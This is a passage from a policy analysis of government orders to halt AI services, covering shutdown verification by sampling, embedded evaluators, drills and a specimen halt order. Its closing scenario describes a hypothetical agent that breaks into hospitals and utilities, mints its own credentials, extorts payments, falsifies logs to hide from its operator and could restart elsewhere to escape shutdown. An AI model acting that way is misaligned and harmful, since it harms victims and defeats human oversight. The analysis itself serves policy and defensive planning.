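A verifier who can't check every endpoint, meaning every server or address where the model could answer, can check a random sample. Suppose 1% of endpoints are still live. Each random check then has a 99% chance of finding nothing, and the chance that *n* independent checks all find nothing is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299:

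ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

If 299 checks all find no live endpoint, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the endpoints are live. A list of 10,000 endpoints could still include up to 99 live ones. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 2,995 checks. Effectiveness checks in drug recalls rely on the same reasoning, but one missed packet of pills can harm only a few people, while one live copy of a model can serve thousands.

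When a list is short, checking every item is better than sampling. Knight Capital's technician missed one of eight servers, and a random check of four would have failed to find it half the time.

The calculation also assumes that each check reliably recognises a live endpoint. If checks miss half of all live endpoints, the number of checks needed rises from 299 to 598. The checks must also be independent, which they are not if they share a weakness. For example, if a provider has blocked its gateway, 299 requests through that gateway will all fail, even if every server behind it is still running.

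A sample that isn't random can be almost useless as evidence that a service has stopped. A provider that chooses which endpoints to show an inspector can leave out the live ones. A verifier who tests only from London or only during office hours can also miss live endpoints by accident.

An incomplete list is worse, because checking more of the listed endpoints does not help. If the provider has left 100 internal test servers off its list, the verifier could check all 10,000 listed endpoints without finding any of them. The verifier therefore has to compare the list with other records, such as cloud bills, equipment purchases and network traffic. Billing records can't identify a model, but they are very useful for finding machines missing from the list.

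### Who could do the checking

Regulators have the strongest claim to the job of checking that a service has stopped, because they can have legal powers that a company can't withdraw. The AI Kill Switch Act would give them this job. But they are short of specialists: the AI Office's evaluation unit, for example, has only 36 people. Government AI institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have more specialists, but their experience is in testing what models can do, which is a different skill from finding every server that runs one.

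Evaluators who already work inside the companies could begin sooner. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

People inside an AI company can check things that outsiders can't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, and that safety depends partly on whether the company's monitoring covers every deployment. A verifier who relied on logs to confirm that a service had stopped would also need to know whether every deployment was covered.

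A claim that a service has stopped should be easier to verify than most claims about safety. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not usually make structured claims that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute. "No server ran this model after 10 p.m." can be cleanly confirmed or refuted, even if the evidence is hard to collect.

Current agreements were not written for this purpose, and some of their terms would hinder it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If a halt order covered such a model and Transluce found it still running, it could tell the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee but could not include this in its public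 report.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that stop Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo therefore could not publish an engineer's remark that a backup cluster was still running without that confirmation or independent evidence. It can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised.

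Anthropic has given METR better terms for reviewing its risk reports. For a review published in October, Anthropic let METR see only the company's internal risk report and could veto publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, Anthropic shared extensive private data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material mattered.

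*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models.

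Evaluators' lack of authority matters most for a halt, because a company defying an order could send them home. A law could protect their access while an order is in force and give them the right to report directly to the regulator. It could also require people with no ties to the company to confirm the evaluators' findings.

### Practising before an emergency

A company that first tests its halt procedure during an emergency will discover its missing servers at the worst possible time. A useful exercise measures more than whether the model went offline:

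- how long each stage took, from authenticating the order to the last answer
- how many copies were missing from the provider's list
- which jobs, credentials and queued messages the agents left behind
- how many customers outside the order's scope lost service
- how long it took to restart safely.

The exercise should also test the verifier. The organisers could secretly start ten copies of a harmless model in different regions, some under false names, and see how many the verifier finds. A verifier who finds only six is not ready to certify that a dangerous model is no longer running.

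The organisers can avoid most harm to users by halting a test model that has no customers, and by connecting its agents to a dummy bank and booking system. This won't reveal every problem with halting a live service, so the provider should also halt a real model occasionally, in one region at a quiet time. It should give notice, include only customers who have agreed and have a working fallback, and decide beforehand when it would call off the exercise. Practice orders need a clear label and their own digital signature, so that nobody mistakes one for a real order.

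Retiring an old model is a good opportunity for a larger rehearsal. Customers have already had weeks to move, so the provider can shut the model down as if an order had just arrived, then let an outside verifier search for remaining copies.

Stock exchanges' data processors run tests four times a year, which is a sensible starting point for AI companies. AI companies should also test again after any major change to their servers or resellers, because a new platform can invalidate last quarter's result. Several companies could use the same outside team. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so competitors have already accepted a common evaluator for related work.

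### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies will object to verification because logs can contain customers' conversations and server records can reveal how a developer trains its models. The company can remove the conversations before sharing the logs, since a verifier usually needs only the model's name, the server and the time of each request. Redactions are also less harmful here than in a risk assessment, as long as the company can't redact the verifier's conclusion that a model is still running.

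The security objection is stronger. A full list of a provider's servers would help an attacker, and an inspector with access to the weights could lose or steal them. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Verifiers should therefore work on the company's premises and equipment, with permission to read records but not to copy weights or operate the off switch.

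The methods differ greatly in how much computing and money they require. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a computing overhead of 70 to 95 times, which is far too much for proving every answer. If an inspector picked one answer in a thousand at random for the provider to prove, the extra computing would be only about 7% to 10%. Placing evaluators inside a company is also expensive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. An accurate list of servers and a protected copy of the logs would cost a large provider much less, and without them even the most expensive inspection could miss a running copy.

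## What scope and deadline a halt order should set

Most powers to halt AI services, whether in force or proposed, don't specify how long a halt can last or what a company must do to end it. The table compares them with older powers over phone networks, markets and medicines. A dash means the published text sets no rule.

| Power | Trigger | Addressee | Unit of scope | Time to comply | Longest duration | Review | Restart |
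|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's suspension rules | Public emergency or public safety | Phone companies | Area and type of service | — | 15 days | Committee of officials within 5 days | On expiry, or if the committee cancels the order |
| US mobile shutdowns (SOP 303) | Officials decide a shutdown is necessary | Carriers | Tunnel, bridge or city | — | — | Federal centre questions the requester first | Same centre authenticates the order to restore |
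| SEC suspension of one share | SEC's opinion that investors and the public interest require it | Brokers, dealers and exchange members | One security | At once | 10 business days | Petition to the SEC, or court | On expiry; extra checks for over-the-counter shares |
| Market circuit breakers | Index falls 7%, 13% or 20% | Exchanges | All shares | At once | Rest of the day | Exchanges report to the SEC afterwards | At a set time |
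| FDA orders on controlled substances | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Companies that distribute the drug | A drug | At once | Date set by FDA | Hearing within 10 days | FDA cancels the order |
| US order of June 2026 | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Anthropic | Two models, by users' nationality | At once | — | — | — |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | System is dangerous and breaks the rules | Company responsible for the system | One AI system | At most 15 working days | — | Company normally comments first; other countries can object | — |
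| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Model provider | One general-purpose model | — | — | Provider answers findings before a fine | — |
| GDPR order, as used on ChatGPT | Breach of privacy law | OpenAI | Data of people in Italy | At once | 3 months for an emergency order by another country's authority; otherwise — | Courts | Published conditions |
| H.R. 9917 (US bill) | A covered incident has occurred | Large AI companies | Model, account or pattern of use | — | — | Petition within 48 hours, then court | — |
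| New clause 12 (UK proposal) | AI helps compromise a network, with catastrophic risk | Data centre operators | Data centre, or an AI system in it | — | — | Report to Parliament within 7 days; High Court after enforcement | Incident report and steps to prevent a repeat |
| California's recommendations | Company refuses to contain a system | Developers | — | At once | — | — | — |

### What the cases have in common

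Officials who can issue an order before a hearing, such as Indian officials and the SEC, can usually keep it in force only for a short time. But they can get around this limit by renewing the order. In the 1970s the SEC stopped trading in a company's shares for more than a year by issuing one ten-day suspension after another, according to the US Supreme Court's *SEC v. Sloan* (1978). A shareholder challenged the suspensions, and the Court ruled that the SEC could not issue a series of them based on the same circumstances. Justice Brennan called the SEC's use of the power "flagrantly abusive". The SEC argued that it needed a broad power, but the Court replied that this could not change what the law allowed.

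A short order can also do lasting harm. Securities Lawyer 101's *Could the SEC Suspend Alibaba, Baidu, NIO and Other Chinese Military-Linked Stocks?* (2026) warns that a ten-day suspension can become a "practical death sentence" for a stock. An AI company could suffer similar harm if its customers moved to a competitor during the halt, so a government should not issue an order on weak evidence just because the order will expire.

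Orders are easiest to obey when they use a unit that the recipient can already separate, such as a company's shares, a batch of pills or a customer account. The June 2026 order used nationality, which Anthropic could not already separate. But a unit that is easy to separate may not match the danger. OpenAI could block Italian internet addresses, but Italians could get around the block with a VPN. San Francisco's railway could easily cut mobile service in four stations to stop a few protesters, but doing so cut off every passenger there.

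Automatic halts need a measurement that everyone accepts, such as the S&P 500 for share prices. Even a clear number isn't sufficient. China's stock market circuit breakers used one, and the regulator withdrew them after four days. H.R. 9917 includes a threshold of $100 million in damage, but no index tracks the damage an AI system has done, so someone would have to estimate it, probably weeks later. Automatic triggers are more promising inside a company, where software could block an agent that makes 50 payments in a minute when it normally makes five.

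Recalls depend on records of who holds the product, but those records help only if someone listed in them can stop the product and is required to. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer that licenses its weights to a firm, which fine-tunes them and runs an agent on rented equipment. The developer knows who has the weights, but the licence gives it no control over the agent or the machines.

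### How fast the service must stop

H.R. 9917 requires a company to preserve evidence and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable". Congress could apply the same phrase to the halt itself. This would suit a regulator that doesn't know the company's systems, and would let a careful company finish a delicate task. The bill already makes some allowance for this, because the Secretary must consider good-faith efforts to comply when setting fines. But a company could interpret the phrase loosely to protect its sales, and a judge would rule on what was practicable only after the harm had occurred.

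A fixed deadline in hours gives engineers a target they can design for and practise meeting. If the deadline is too short, though, the company will stop more than the order requires, as Anthropic did in June. It is better to fix the deadline but let the company ask for more time only for a named task, and only if it explains what would go wrong without the extra time.

A single deadline is easy to check but works badly for AI agents. According to AI Radar's summary of Amazon's launch notice, Fable 5 can work for several days and delegate to sub-agents. A one-hour deadline would leave many tasks half done, while a three-day deadline would let the company keep accepting new customers in the meantime. Separate deadlines for new sessions and running tasks solve both problems, but a dangerous agent could use the extra time to do more damage, so the order also has to name any actions that must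 stop immediately.

Resellers need their own deadline if they run the model themselves, as Amazon did in June. A company that only passes requests to the provider, as Netlify did, does not need one because those requests fail once the provider stops the model.

### Who receives the order and who gives it

A developer can usually stop one model and leave the rest running, so it is the natural recipient of an order to halt a hosted service. A cloud company can stop machines when the developer refuses or has lost control. The deployer knows which jobs are unfinished and which credentials the agent holds. The authority should choose among the three based on what has to stop, and may need to send orders to all of them. However, each additional recipient has to authenticate the order and may assume that another has already acted.

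In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) recommend first finding the least disruptive control that will end the incident, then finding whoever owns it. This is a good way to decide who should receive the order, but it works only if the authority has a current list of contacts.

The electricity company is a poor choice of recipient for a halt order. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control. Backup power also kept data centres running in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues consider a court order against the firms involved more realistic if the firms will not act voluntarily. They also criticise current proposals for focusing on who decides and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

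A minister can act within minutes, has access to secret intelligence and answers to voters, but may want to punish a company that has criticised the government. An independent regulator is harder to misuse and usually knows more about the technology, but it may have too few staff to judge a new danger at night or over a weekend. A judge offers the most protection against abuse but is least able to monitor a fast-moving incident.

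A reasonable combination is for the regulator to order a short halt and for a judge to decide whether it continues. The minister could ask the regulator to act but could not sign the order.

### Review, compensation and exemptions

A hearing before the halt can expose a mistake or lead to a narrower remedy, and it suits a slow danger such as an unreliable recruitment program. When an AI agent is emptying bank accounts, the hearing has to come after the halt begins, but it should come soon enough for the ruling to take effect before the halt ends.

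Review and restart also need separate procedures. Under the US Code, a court reviewing an SEC suspension considers the information the SEC had when it issued the order. This is a fair way to judge the SEC's decision, but it would not help an AI company that has since fixed the fault. The company needs a way to present new evidence and ask to restart.

Compensation would make officials more careful and could save a small company that did nothing wrong. The Sobel clause would let the High Court order it in some cases. But a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could claim about $4.1 billion in lost sales for a 30-day halt of everything it sells, and officials who feared such a claim might wait too long to order a halt. Capping compensation and paying it only when the authority had no reasonable grounds would reduce this danger, but would also leave many innocent customers without compensation.

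Hospitals and power companies have a strong case for an exemption, since losing a tool suddenly can be worse than using a faulty one for another day. But an attacker could target the exempt accounts, and a model acting against its operators is especially dangerous in a hospital. An exemption should therefore apply only when the fault lies with particular users or a particular function. It should also be short, because a permanent one would remove these organizations' reason to prepare a fallback.

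### Abuse and delay

A halt law should treat misusing the power and failing to use it in time as equally serious. Jammu and Kashmir's long shutdown shows what can happen when a government faces too few limits, and Knight Capital's losses show what can happen when a halt comes too late. Guarding against only one of these mistakes will probably cause more of the other. For example, requiring certainty before a halt would prevent some politically motivated orders but also some necessary ones.

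Some rules reduce both risks. A secure channel makes a forged order less likely and a real one faster to obey. A short expiry limits the harm from a mistaken order, so officials can more reasonably act on incomplete evidence.

Officials should have a deadline too. Article 79 sets none for an authority's evaluation. A law could require the regulator to decide within, say, four hours of a credible emergency report and to record its reasons whether it acts or not. Colgan and colleagues warn that a shutdown can fail because people disagree about whether an AI system is out of control, and that a capable system could cause such disagreement by deceiving them. A deadline would at least force a decision, though it could also lead a nervous official to order an unnecessary halt.

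### A specimen order

The order below is for an AI agent service like the one that pays the wholesaler's invoices. Its figures are illustrations, not tested standards. Each deadline starts when the addressee receives the order through a secure channel.

| Term | What the order would require | Case or engineering limit behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | State the incident, the evidence and the harm expected | Anthropic could not answer a letter that gave no details |
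| Addressees | The provider, every reseller that runs the model, and affected deployers | The June order bound only Anthropic; licensed copies may be outside the developer's control |
| Scope | Named accounts, tools or model versions that the addressee can already separate | Anthropic could not sort users by nationality |
| New sessions | Refuse them within 30 minutes | Blocking the gateway is fast, but the provider must first authenticate the order |
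| Dangerous actions | Block any action the order names within 30 minutes, even in the middle of a task | Knight Capital kept trading while staff looked for the fault |
| Other running tasks | Stop at the next safe point, within 2 hours | Stopping between linked steps leaves records that disagree |
| Credentials | Revoke each one when its task stops, and all of them within 3 hours; staff keep a separate one for refunds and cancellations | A credential can outlast the agent, and the clean-up needs access |
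| Resellers | Stop their copies within 2 hours of receiving their own order | Amazon's notice came about four hours after the June letter |
| Report | Within 6 hours, list what has stopped and what has not; preserve weights and logs; allow outside verification within 3 days | An acknowledgement does not prove that queued work has stopped |
| Critical users | Registered hospitals and utilities may continue for 24 hours with a person approving each action, unless the model itself is suspect | Some valsartan patients had no replacement after three months |
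| Expiry | 7 days; a judge may extend it to 30 days in total if the danger continues | The SEC renewed ten-day suspensions for more than a year |
| Review | A judge hears a challenge within 2 days; the order stays in force meanwhile | Indian shutdowns can end before the committee meets |
| Restart | The company passes a published test for the fault and accounts for unfinished tasks; if the regulator does not answer within 3 days, a judge decides | Italy published conditions for ChatGPT; the June order had none |

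Under the two-hour limit, developers would need to build agents so that a three-day job reaches a safe point at least every two hours. The price correction in the earlier example takes only 40 minutes, so it could finish in time.

A halt order should also be limited to its stated purpose. The Government of India's *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024* (2024) restrict each suspension to addressing the reasons stated in the order. Under the same rule, a regulator that halted an agent's payments because of fraud could not use the order to block the agent from news websites.

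The test a service must pass to restart is the hardest term to write. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 passed a clear test, but that test covered only one known jailbreak technique. Requiring a model to resist every possible jailbreak would be worse, because probably no model could do it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the lack of a set process for approving models the biggest lesson of the episode.

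After 30 days the authority would have to use an ordinary procedure, with a full hearing, to keep the service off the market. A dangerous model could return to the market if that procedure were too slow. Legislators could let a judge extend the halt until the hearing ends, provided the authority has already begun it.

### A stolen credential used through one account

Suppose a thief steals the login to the wholesaler's account and tells the agent to pay a fake supplier once a minute. The provider can see which account is sending the requests, so the order names only that account. The order also lists payments as a dangerous action, and a copy goes to the wholesaler's bank.

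The provider and the bank have 30 minutes to block the payments, during which the thief could make 30 more. If payments had the same two-hour limit as other tasks, the thief could make 120. The price correction can safely finish, and the provider's other customers notice nothing. The wholesaler's staff pay genuine invoices through the bank's website until they have new credentials.

The order could fail if the thief has created a second login. The wholesaler therefore has to check for new keys and scheduled payments before the account restarts. It does not need to test the model, because the model was not at fault.

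A government order would probably be unnecessary. The wholesaler would call its provider and bank, and both would want to stop the fraud. Waiting for a regulator would slow the response. An order would matter if the provider or bank refused, or if nobody could reach the right person.

### A model acting against its operator across many clients

The scenario in Colgan and colleagues' paper is a much harder test. An agent built for commercial cyber operations gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It also sends false logs to the firm that runs it, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong for several weeks.

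The specimen's normal deadlines would work badly here. Refusing new sessions would achieve little, because the agent already has access to its victims. Letting the agent reach a safe point would give it two more hours to hide or move. The order would have to name every action as dangerous, cancel the exemption for hospitals and require the data centre to disconnect the firm's machines within 30 minutes. An order to the original developer would not stop the agent, because the developer has no control over it.

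The victims would also have to remove the agent's credentials. If there were 300 victims and 95% finished on time, 15 would still be exposed. The regulator would need evidence from the data centre and the victims, because the agent may have falsified the logs behind the firm's report.

Under H.R. 9917, the government might not be able to send the firm an order, because a mid-sized firm would probably earn less than $500 million from the technology. A halt law meant to cover this case can't rely on the recipient's revenue alone.

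Even a well-drafted order might fail. Colgan and colleagues caution that cutting the power or disconnecting the agent's machines is unlikely to work if the agent can restart elsewhere faster than people can find it and issue an order. The 30-minute deadline also starts only when the data centre receives the order, and by then the agent has had several weeks to prepare.
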